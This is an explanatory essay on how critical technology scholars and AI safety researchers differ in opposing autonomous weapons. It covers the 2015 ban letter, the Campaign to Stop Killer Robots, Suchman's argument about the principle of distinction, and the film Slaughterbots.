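# Why critical technology scholars and AI safety researchers diverge on autonomous weapons

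## Autonomous weapons and the two groups that oppose them

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. States have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus.

Two groups of researchers oppose autonomous weapons for different reasons. Critical technology scholars ("critical scholars") come from science and technology studies and from political economy. They object to the militaries and companies that build the weapons, and they distrust claims that the weapons are precise. AI safety researchers ("safety researchers") work on AI because they fear that it could cause a global or existential catastrophe. They fear that autonomous weapons could lead to cheap mass killing, escalation to nuclear war and loss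 of human control. The two groups have sometimes acted together but often have not, in large part because they see the problem differently.

### One strike and the person behind it

In the simplest kind of wartime drone strike, an operator watches video of a truck on a road, concludes that the men in it are fighters, then aims and fires a missile that kills them.

The operator could use a decision support system, which is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. It compares the truck with patterns in earlier data and draws a red box around it, and the operator presses a button. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when engineers wrote the rules by hand as decision trees. Developers now train them on data. Recent versions can recognise soldiers or tanks in live sensor feeds, combine radar with phone calls and social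 media posts, and rank possible courses of action.

In another case, the operator picks the truck herself, but jamming then cuts the radio link, so software steers the missile the rest of the way and nobody can abort the strike. Wood and colleagues call this "last mile targeting".

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Bareis and Bächle, *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*). For example, a commander might enter an area, a time window and a description of what counts as a target, then launch a drone and turn to other work. If the software later matches a truck to the description, the drone fires a missile at it. The definition concerns only what the weapon does, so it can cover very different machines. Bareis and Bächle list drones, ground and sea vehicles,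 robot soldiers and even computer viruses among the things people have meant by the term.

The law of war's rule of distinction, which requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, applies however the strike comes about. If the truck was carrying farm workers, civilians died in every version. Depending on the version, an investigator would look for the mistake in the operator's reading of the video, the data behind the red box, or the commander's description of a target.

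Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. An operator who has seen the red box come up right forty times may press the button the next time without looking at the truck. A person formally made the decision, but the result is close to what the autonomous drone would have produced. Wood and colleagues list this bias, along with a general tendency to act rather than wait, among the common objections to decision support. They also insist that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. Automation bias is a good example because it can distort an operator's approval of a strike, and an autonomous strike has no such approval. The concern there is the commander's trust in the machine before launch.

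People who want a legal limit often ask for meaningful human control, the disputed standard that a person must understand and be able to direct or stop a particular use of force. An operator who can see the video, knows how often the software errs and has time to refuse would probably meet it, but one with a few seconds and a long queue of flagged targets probably would not. The commander's case is harder, because some would say that a small area, a short time window and a narrow description of the target give enough control, while others would say that nobody controls a killing they do not know about. Bareis and Bächle think people construct the meanings of both "autonomous" and "meaningful human control" as they argue about regulation. They point out that critics of anti-personnel landmines, which can do equal harm, never pressed so hard for explicit human oversight. But most states banned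 those mines outright, which weakens the comparison.

### Critical scholars

Science and technology studies (STS) is the study of how people make knowledge and machines, and how these change social life. Its practitioners often observe what users and engineers actually do. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who writes on military AI, became known in the 1980s for a study of people struggling with a supposedly intelligent photocopier at Xerox. Jutta Weber, at Paderborn in Germany, has studied drone warfare and claims about its precision. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, has argued that people must not delegate the authority to kill to a machine. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist in London, asks what allows anyone to present an instrument of killing as ethical. Her question is directed at the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2009 that autonomous weapons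 could fight more justly than soldiers.

Political economy adds questions about money and power: who pays for a system, who sells it, and who depends on the seller afterwards. The main institution in this field is the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre on the social effects of AI. It has written that AI "is fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech".

The STS idea that matters most for autonomous weapons is the sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of a future technology that shapes what institutions fund, fear and regulate. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who coined the term, wrote of "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", and Jasanoff later added the fears that go with such visions. Bareis and Bächle give the drone as an example. Most military drones of the 2000s and 2010s were remote-controlled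 aircraft, but images and reports of clean, exact strikes made it easy to imagine that the machine would next pick the target itself. Rivalry has a similar effect. The United States founded its defence research agency, DARPA, in 1958 after the shock of the Soviet Sputnik satellite, and a picture of opponents getting ahead has helped to justify fast and secret research there ever since.

Bareis and Bächle extend this argument to ethical debate itself. On their view, people who argue over whether a killer robot could be just are also helping to make such robots seem real and near. This applies most strongly to safety researchers, whose case rests largely on scenarios. But a frightening scenario can influence budgets and also be correct, so identifying whose interests it serves does not refute it.

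A critical scholar would ask who decided that trucks on this road are suspicious, which company sold the software, and what the army means by "precise". A missile strike can be precise in the sense that it hits the truck it was aimed at, even if that truck was the wrong target.

### Safety researchers

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into a technical agenda with five problems, including how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check. The central fear is loss of control, where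 people can no longer predict, correct or stop what an AI system does.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is the most active organisation of this kind on weapons. Its stated purpose, quoted in a note above Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023), is to reduce "global catastrophic and existential risks facing humanity". Its founders include the physicists Max Tegmark, who is its president, and Anthony Aguirre. The best-known scientist to campaign with it against autonomous weapons has been Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on the problem of control.

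Many in this group hold some form of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future, especially from human extinction, is a key moral priority. Critics consider this view dangerous. An essay on the blog Schneier on Security warns that a dogmatic longtermist would willingly sacrifice the well-being of people alive today to prevent a prophesied extinction. This criticism applies less well to arguments about near-term risk, because anyone who expects an AI catastrophe within a decade can want to prevent it for the sake of people alive today, whatever they believe about the far future.

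A safety researcher would consider risks beyond this particular truck. A militia might buy ten thousand such drones and need no soldiers to aim them, or two countries' systems might react to each other faster than any officer could step in. Even if each drone worked exactly as its maker intended, the danger would come from the drones' numbers, low price and speed.

### People who fit neither label

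Neither group is uniform, and many people fit partly in both. In 2022, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut co-wrote a paper on how AI already in use could affect decisions about nuclear war, climate change and other existential threats. She objected when FLI cited it a year later, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Many of the lawyers, roboticists and diplomats who work on autonomous weapons belong to neither group.

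In May 2023, a one-sentence statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A critical scholar may therefore see the language of existential risk as coming from the firms whose power she studies.

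Engineers were studying accidents in nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works long before either side began using the word "safety". In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) count both that tradition and STS among the roots of today's research on AI safety and ethics. An essay from the Edinburgh Futures Institute argues that newer AI safety work narrows the field, and that nobody ever got ahead of a technology's risks by discarding what people already knew about making it safe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that, on algorithmic bias and misinformation, the definition of safety that AI safety researchers apply in practice differs from the one they profess.

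Some reject the division into two camps. The linguist Emily Bender, in an essay that OODA Loop reposted, called talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics ahistorical. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas prefer to describe two overlapping communities.

### How separate the wider fields are

The available counts cover AI ethics and AI safety as whole fields. AI ethics, which deals with matters such as bias, privacy and accountability, is the large field closest to critical technology scholarship, though the two differ considerably.

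Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. After they used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, 6,442 papers remained. They classified papers with keywords from only one list as pure safety (2,874) or pure ethics (2,959), and papers with keywords from both as mixed (609). They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

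In the resulting network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Random pairing between two groups of similar size would give about half, so the separation is real. But it is less clear than the figure suggests, because the calculation does not include a separate category for ties to mixed authors, who make up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. The within-field share is 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, which means about 2.77 safety–safety ties and 2.14 ethics–ethics ties for every tie between the fields. Together, 4.92 of every 5.92 ties stay within a field, which already gives the full 83.1%. The calculation therefore either drops mixed authors or assigns them to one of the two fields.

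The distances between people are less dramatic. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, against 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs were connected, so ethics authors were slightly further from one another than from safety authors. By seven steps, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant. According to the abstract, 5% of papers also carry over 85% of the connections between the fields, but in the results it is the best-connected 5% of authors who carry 88.1% of the shortest routes. The share was 86.4% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from a few prolific people who connect authors regardless of field.

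Roytburg and Miller see two arguments behind the separation. Ethics researchers say that attention to unlikely, extreme risks takes money and talent away from work on harms that already fall on marginalised people. Researchers on the engineering side reply that calls for "justice" are too vague to build into a system.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how AI ethics and AI safety papers engage with the other field's ideas. They distinguish four forms of engagement. Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. Disengagement means avoiding the substance of the dispute. In compartmentalised coexistence, both sides present their views at the same conference or in the same document without addressing the disagreement. Critical bridging means setting out the disagreement openly while looking for work to do together. They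 gathered 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety, and had a language model score each one on two scales.

| Form | Takes up the other field's positions | Combines both fields' concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | yes | no | 32 |
| Disengagement | no | no | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | no | yes | 72 |
| Critical bridging | yes | yes | 59 |

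Disengagement thus accounts for 95.4% of the papers with a readable full text. It is defined as a deliberate refusal, but the scoring also counts papers that never bring up ethics, such as one on the inner workings of a neural network, so much of the 95.4% is probably ordinary specialisation. The small categories also depend on fine judgements, and human checkers agreed only moderately with the model until they had read its reasons and revised some of their own scores. Still, 1.48% of ethics papers confronted the other field, compared with 0.34% of safety papers, and that difference is large enough to take seriously.

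Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 experts and conducted 17 interviews. Technical researchers valued studies with human participants less than other respondents did, and worked across disciplines less often. This matters for weapons because only research on people can show whether an operator really checks the red box. Most of the sample came through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so the wider population may be more divided.

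None of this measures how critical scholars and safety researchers deal with each other over weapons. Roytburg and Miller cover twelve conferences, none of them on law, STS or arms control, where much of the writing on autonomous weapons appears. Their keyword lists put "AI weaponization" and "AI arms race" under safety and "meaningful human control" under ethics, so a paper on autonomous weapons could count as mixed just because it uses terms from both lists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave out funding, lobbying and geopolitics, which critical scholars of military AI take as their subject, and concede that these may be the main drivers of confrontation. People who oppose a weapon together usually sign a letter or address a meeting of diplomats, and a count of co-authored papers includes neither.

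### The pause letter of 2023

The best-known dispute between the two fields concerned AI in general. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had published an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, issued another, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. It warned of "loss of control of our civilization" and eventually drew 31,810 signatures. The first work in its references was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which says that AI is already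 causing harm and that its harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes their list of harms: exploited workers and data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They did share some of the letter's demands. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their support for watermarking, which they had proposed themselves in 2021, and their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed it. Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper did not imply its authors endorsed the letter. The two groups did not form a coalition. FLI saw the danger in the power of the next system, while the four critics saw it in the conduct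 of the companies, which could have kept selling their existing products during a six-month pause in training.

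## The ban campaign and the 2015 open letter

Nearly eight years before the pause letter, FLI published a letter that critical scholars did sign. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons, and Lucy Suchman signed it, as did Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the head of Google DeepMind. Humanitarian groups had already been campaigning for much the same ban for two years, and a small committee of academics had been asking for something broader since 2009.

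### From Sheffield to an international campaign

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield in September 2009. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) asked states to start discussing arms control for military robots. It proposed prohibiting armed autonomous systems, and also limiting armed robots that a person operates and banning nuclear-armed unmanned vehicles and robot weapons in space.

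A year later, participants at a workshop in Berlin passed a longer statement by majority vote, and 21 people, including Suchman, endorsed it by name. They wanted to limit the number, range and endurance of the remotely operated armed vehicles a state could field. Most of their reasons concerned war itself, such as the worry that armed robots speed up fighting until people can no longer make responsible decisions. They also warned of "the loss of human control" over the use of force, fearing that armies would hand the decisions to machines. Safety researchers use almost the same words for a machine that people cannot stop.

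Humanitarian organisations joined later. In March 2012 Article 36, a small British disarmament group, became the first non-governmental organisation (NGO) to call for a ban, according to its own *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*. Seven NGOs met in New York that October and set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In November, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report arguing for a ban, and the Pentagon issued a policy on autonomy in weapons. *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (Anderson and Waxman, 2017) dates the public debate from those two documents.

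The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London on 23 April 2013. In its launch statement, the Campaign (2013) demanded a treaty and national laws banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. Nine NGOs formed its steering committee, including Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Article 36 and Mines Action Canada. Several had helped win bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and IPS's *Global Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Will Sidestep Landmines* (2013) presented the new effort as a repeat of that work.

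The founders expected autonomous weapons to lack the judgement needed to tell soldiers from civilians. They thought it was unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the maker of some component would be held responsible for a wrongful killing. They also feared an arms race, and thought governments would go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were likely to die.

Human Rights Watch's *Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) reports that states agreed to hold talks under the CCW within six months of the campaign's launch. Delegations from 87 countries attended the first meeting, in May 2014, where Article 36 proposed that they focus on meaningful human control over individual attacks, according to its *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* (2015). ICRAC's members decided that the discussion they had asked for in 2009 was under way,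 and Sauer's *ICRAC's new mission statement* (2014) announced their next request, a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons "in all circumstances".

### Russell's letter

FLI was younger than the Campaign. Its founders included Jaan Tallinn, who had also co-founded Skype and helped start Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The letter on weapons was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). Heather Roff, then an academic at the University of Denver, helped draft it. Russell and Roff had both spoken to the diplomats in Geneva that April, so they knew the Campaign's issues well.

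Russell and the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh presented the letter on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. A day later, Tegmark (2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other signatories in *Open letter on AI weapons*. By the following January, 3,037 researchers had signed, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). They included at least 14 current and past presidents of professional societies, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and 21 of his staff. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) lists two of the centre's co-founders and three of its advisers (Stephen Hawking, Musk and Russell) among the signatories. But far more AI researchers signed than worked on existential risk in 2015, and Noam Chomsky signed too.

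The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36. The word "offensive" made the proposed ban narrower than the Campaign's, because it would still allow defensive systems such as those that shoot down incoming missiles.

### The letter's argument

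The signatories first argued that states could deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades", and gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet certain criteria. A similar weapon already existed for attacking ships. Geographical Imaginations' blog post *Crossing the line* quotes a *New York Times* account of a test off southern California. A bomber launched an experimental missile, which broke off contact with its operators halfway, chose one of three ships and hit it. The Pentagon called the missile only semi-autonomous. Ships are much easier to recognise than enemy combatants, and a decade later Bareis and Bächle still considered weapons completely beyond human control to be largely a conceptual possibility. But the quadcopter in the letter is less independent than that, and would count as autonomous even if a commander had chosen the area, the time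 and the criteria.

The signatories warned that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also thought automation was inevitable, but they opposed a ban. They argued that automation enters the battlefield in small steps, because fighting keeps getting faster and governments want to protect their own soldiers. If they are right, no single step looks like the start of a race, and negotiators will struggle to say what a treaty should forbid.

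The signatories expected the arms race to end in cheap mass production. Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, need no rare materials, so the signatories thought they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. They considered such weapons ideal for assassinations and for killing members of a particular ethnic group. The prediction is frightening and plausible, but it poses a problem for the proposed ban. If anyone can build the weapon from ordinary parts, a treaty among states will not stop a militia from doing so. A treaty might still help, since many black-market Kalashnikovs came from state arsenals. Keeping armies from ordering autonomous drones by the million would cut off that source, but militias could still get commercial drones and home-made targeting software.

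The signatories were also concerned about their own profession. They compared themselves with chemists and biologists, most of whom have no wish to make weapons, and feared that others would "tarnish their field" by building AI weapons and provoke a public backlash against AI. Many critical scholars would reject the premise that public distrust of AI is something to avoid, because they often think the distrust is deserved.

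The letter's argument does not depend on existential risk. It does not mention extinction, superintelligence or machines escaping control, and someone who finds all three fanciful could accept every step. The arms race comes closest, because a safety researcher may expect military rivalry to make states careless with all kinds of AI, but the letter does not make that argument. FLI was also not alone in using the language of catastrophe. Human Rights Watch later made the same comparison with gunpowder and nuclear weapons, and may have borrowed it from the letter. Asaro (2015), in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, linked the letter to the seventieth anniversary of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The letter differs from the Campaign's case mainly by leaving out the problems of telling soldiers from civilians and deciding who is accountable for a death.

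### What Suchman and Weber mean by autonomy

In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, Suchman (2015) explained that she had signed the open letter because armies were gradually automating the identification of people as legitimate targets. She did not think anyone could do this reliably or say who would be responsible. She also worried about what sociologists of technology call irreversibility, in which a project becomes harder to abandon each year as money, careers and infrastructure build up around it. This gave her a reason to act quickly without conceding that an arms race was inevitable.

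Suchman and Jutta Weber set out the theory behind this in *Human–machine autonomies* (2016). They reject the view that military automation advances on its own. They trace the engineering idea of autonomy back to cybernetics, the study of feedback and control that developed in the 1940s. In cybernetics, a machine has a purpose if it keeps correcting its course towards a goal, as a homing torpedo does when it steers towards the sound of a ship. Later robots respond more flexibly to their surroundings, and some learn from data, but a designer still decides what they should seek and what counts as finding it. A weapon that is autonomous in this sense carries out programmed, target-seeking behaviour.

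For Suchman, human autonomy means directing oneself in conditions that no rule has fully described. Engineers and salesmen often conflate it with machine autonomy. Geographical Imaginations reports that at a trade fair in 2014, Itzhar Jona of Israel Aerospace Industries promoted a drone that crashes into its target as one that "thinks and decides for itself". On Suchman and Weber's view, the drone follows a search procedure that its designers wrote and its operator may not understand.

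In their view, independent action does not distinguish people from machines, because people also act through their equipment. A drone strike, for instance, requires an operator, a screen, software, orders and a chain of command, and none of these could carry it out alone. The useful question is therefore which arrangement leaves someone able to judge the target and answer for the result.

This creates a difficulty for anyone drafting a treaty, who needs a firm line between human and machine decisions. Suchman and Weber say that people draw that line rather than find it, yet they still want the law to draw it for the sake of accountability. Their position is coherent, just as most countries set a legal age of adulthood though nobody supposes that a person changes overnight on that birthday. The theory does weaken the idea that no one would be responsible for an autonomous weapon. If no machine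 "acts outside of relations with humans", in the words of Suchman and Thimm's (2024) title, then the commander and the designers can still be blamed, even though no person judged the particular target.

### Distinction and the frightened soldier

Suchman took the argument to the CCW in April 2016, in a briefing for diplomats who were trying to define autonomous weapons. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, but Suchman (2016) points out in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* that it offers no definition of a civilian that a programmer could use. A 1977 treaty defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. Soldiers apply the rule by working out what is going on around them, which armies call situational awareness. Suchman argued that a computer's designers must specify beforehand the conditions under which it should act, and that nobody can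 do this for combat.

Sensors do not reliably distinguish fighters from civilians. They can detect a person, and perhaps a uniform, but many fighters now do not wear one. Face recognition needs a database of known enemies, and profiles of suspicious behaviour also catch people who merely act like enemies.

Suchman argued that testing could not solve the problem either, borrowing a point that the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s about Strategic Defense Initiative software, which was meant to help shoot down Soviet missiles. Engineers can check that a program meets its specification, but they can only find out whether the specification fits a real war through repeated trials in realistic conditions, which nobody can run for such a weapon. Suchman concluded that lethal autonomous weapons violate the law of war and that states should prohibit them.

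Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whom Elke Schwarz criticises, preferred to compare machines with soldiers as they actually behave. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* he proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against rules from the law of war and blocks any attack that breaks them. He argued that a robot does not panic or take revenge, and that it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain because it has no life to protect. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. He did not want robots to replace soldiers altogether, and he later supported a moratorium until robots could meet the legal standard.

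Arkin has a point that machines should be compared with human soldiers. The law does not require soldiers to be infallible, and Suchman herself says that soldiers find distinction increasingly hard. If a machine killed fewer civilians by mistake than people did in the same conditions, the rule of distinction would be a reason to use it.

But the survey is evidence of cruelty and stress, so it doesn't address Suchman's problem of knowing who the target is. If the truck on the road is carrying farm workers, a calm machine may be no better than a calm operator at telling this from the air. The machine could wait to see whether the men open fire, but so could a person flying the drone from a distant base, who has no fear of being shot either. That makes the remote operator a fairer comparison than the frightened soldier. Against that operator, Arkin's case applies only when the enemy has jammed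 the link or events move too fast for anyone to look.

Suchman's claim that a machine needs an unambiguous definition is less convincing now. Software has learned to recognise cats from examples, although nobody has written a usable definition of a cat. Current AI models can describe an unfamiliar scene and reason about what the people in it are doing. In 2016 she wrote that there was no evidence of progress on situational awareness, but there is now. She had considered machine learning, but argued that it still depends on data in a specified format.

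She could make a stronger reply, that it is harder to train a system to recognise fighters than cats. Anyone can check whether a picture of a cat has the right label, but armies often do not know whom they have killed, so they often lack reliable examples of fighters. Unlike cats, enemy fighters can also disguise themselves, study how a system picks its targets and change their behaviour to defeat it. These problems support the conclusion that nobody has shown that a machine can tell fighters from civilians in open combat as the law requires, which is more cautious than her own conclusion. She puts the burden of proof on the people who want to field the weapons, which seems right given how hard the weapons are to test.

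Opponents of a ban have replied that a treaty would add nothing, because weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants are already illegal. But a treaty would add to existing law, because without one each army judges whether its own weapons are legal.

The distinction argument is in tension with FLI's letter. Suchman doubts that the weapons can do what the law requires, while the signatories fear that they will work. Both can be right, because a warlord who wants to kill an ethnic group does not need to tell combatants from civilians, and weapons using a crude profile that is often wrong would still kill thousands. But as machines get better at recognising people, Suchman's objection weakens and the signatories have more to fear.

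### Weapons that stay under human control

Between 2009 and 2015 the demands narrowed.

| Text | Autonomous weapons | Armed systems that a person operates |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2009 | Discuss a prohibition | Discuss limits on range, weapons and deployment |
| Berlin workshop, 2010 | Prohibit | Restrict range, payload, endurance and numbers, and development of very small systems |
| Campaign, 2013 | Prohibit development, production and use | No demand |
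| FLI letter, 2015 | Ban offensive ones beyond meaningful human control | Remotely piloted drones expressly excluded |

Suchman endorsed both the Berlin statement, which would have restricted remotely operated drones, and the letter, which excluded them. In 2015 she called such drones controversial but a different class of weapon, and cited Roff's defence of the exclusion. Roff had told the BBC that military lawyers check the targets of American drone strikes, so a human being makes the decision and can be held responsible for it.

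The narrower demand was more practical because several armies already flew armed drones and would not have given them up, whereas almost nobody admitted to wanting a machine that kills on its own. But a government could accept the whole demand and keep building decision support systems. Suchman saw part of this danger, and told the diplomats in 2016 that automation keeps shortening the time people have to assess a situation and could make meaningful human control impossible. But in the same paper she described human control as a sharp dividing line rather than a matter of degree, which suits a treaty but makes it easy to overlook an operator who has only a few seconds to decide. Her contribution to Bareis and Bächle's 2025 book has a wider aim, which its subtitle describes as expanding meaningful human control "from Military Operations to Democratic Governance".

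Safety researchers also made a concession on nuclear weapons. Escalation to nuclear war is among their chief fears, but the letter mentions nuclear arms only for comparison and does not address the use of AI in nuclear command. ICRAC's founders had wanted to ban nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles.

### One demand, two organisations

FLI and the Campaign worked closely together without merging. The Campaign welcomed the letter on the day of its release, and the copy that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) circulated adds a list of notable signatories. According to a note to Suchman's 2015 article, FLI also funded a project by Roff, in collaboration with Article 36, a founding member of the Campaign, to develop the concept of meaningful human control and collect data on weapons that already had autonomous functions. This research grant did not make FLI a sponsor of the Campaign, and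 it is less clear whether FLI ever joined the Campaign or paid into its budget. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021) lists an FLI pledge among that year's events. The Campaign grew from 68 NGOs in 29 countries at the start of 2017 to 100 in 54 countries by the end of 2018.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter argued in *Lost Causes* (2014) that a few well-connected organisations largely decide which problems become international campaigns. The campaign to ban autonomous weapons fits this account, since ICRAC's founders made their case in 2009 but a coalition formed only after established disarmament groups took it up. Those groups had already succeeded by presenting weapons as objects that harm civilians indiscriminately and that states should therefore outlaw, and they brought this approach to the campaign.

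Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, German political scientists, doubt that the landmine campaign's model suits autonomous weapons. Landmines are recognisable objects and had visible victims, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and in 2013 the Campaign had no victims to show. Sauer is an insider who endorsed the Berlin statement and announced ICRAC's new mission in 2014. In a 2019 article, he and Rosert advised campaigners to put human dignity before distinction, because better sensors and software could one day answer the complaint that machines hit the wrong people. The dignity argument is that it is wrong to leave the decision to kill a person to a machine that cannot understand death, however accurate it is. A sceptic can reply that a landmine does not understand death either, and that being killed by a bomb is not obviously more dignified.

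The signatories' fear of cheap mass killing does not depend on the weapons hitting the wrong people either. Two years after the letter, FLI dramatized that fear in a short film, *Slaughterbots*, in which the drones nearly always find their intended targets.

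## The film Slaughterbots and the claim that drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Stuart Russell decided to make *Slaughterbots* after a 2016 meeting at West Point, the US military academy. A senior defence official told the visitors that his experts had considered the objections to autonomous weapons and saw no risk of accidentally creating Skynet, the hostile machine intelligence in the *Terminator* films. Russell had spent three years warning about a different danger. He recalls in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that the articles and slides were clearly not working, and that he had just seen a short film about video game addiction that made its point very well.

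### A sales pitch and two massacres

Russell wrote a one-page outline, a British company called Space Digital turned it into a script, and FLI paid for the production. Russell told Crowder (2017) of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that little of the outline survived.

The film lasts just under eight minutes. It opens with the chief executive of StratoEnergetics, a fictional arms maker, showing an audience a drone that fits in his palm. The drone has a camera, face recognition and a small shaped charge, an explosive that directs its force in one direction. It flies at a mannequin and blows open the head. He says a $25 million order buys enough drones to kill half a city, "the bad half", and that nuclear weapons are now obsolete. Then unknown attackers use the drones to kill members of the US Congress and, later, hundreds of students at the University of Edinburgh. The drones find politically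 active students through their social media profiles. At the end, Russell appears as himself and asks viewers to help prevent this future.

The Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots* went online on 13 November 2017, and diplomats saw it that month at the CCW meeting in Geneva. It had over two million views within weeks and about 75 million by Stuart Russell's later count. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the film's fictional sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

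Russell thought two years was more realistic, if a country committed to the work as the United States had to the atomic bomb. He told Crowder that a good team could build a quadcopter in a few months that would fly into a building, recognise a particular person and hand over a rose. The explosive was also plausible. In 2018 a Swiss government drone centre detonated a three-gram shaped charge against a model head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving.

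### The scalability argument

Somebody has to aim each rifle, tank or piloted drone, so killing a hundred thousand people with them takes something like an army, and soldiers cost money, may reveal the plan and sometimes refuse orders. An autonomous weapon finds its own target after launch, so one person can send ten thousand as easily as ten. The number of deaths then depends on how many weapons the attacker can buy and deliver. Russell told Crowder that once machines do the killing, "you can have as much death as you want". He compared this with Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each one, and which can add capacity by buying more hardware.

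Removing the person also allows the weapon to be smaller. Russell (2022) imagined drones smaller than a tin of shoe polish, with a million of them in one shipping container. Their owner could order them to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of a religious group, without destroying the buildings. He also pointed out that a nuclear war starts with an unmistakable event, while a drone war could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without anyone noticing that it had passed a threshold.

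Whether this makes a swarm a weapon of mass destruction depends partly on the definition. Since 1948, the United Nations has used the term for nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and for any later weapon of comparable destructive effect. Anthony Aguirre of FLI proposed a different test in 2020, which is whether one person using the weapon can directly kill many people with very little support. A swarm meets this test if one person can launch it. But a small drone flies for about ten minutes, so a crew must still charge the batteries and bring the containers to within a kilometre or two of the victims, though the crew need not know what is inside.

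Russell came to this argument after some frustration with the humanitarian one. Human Rights Watch recruited him in 2013 with an email about robots that might shoot children carrying toy guns. He later called the emphasis on accidental targeting a strategic mistake, and thought that governments defending the weapons as more accurate made the same error. When these governments claim that autonomous weapons would spare civilians, they assume that armies will use them much as they now use piloted drones. If more people use the weapons, more often and for worse purposes, better aim will not keep civilian deaths down.

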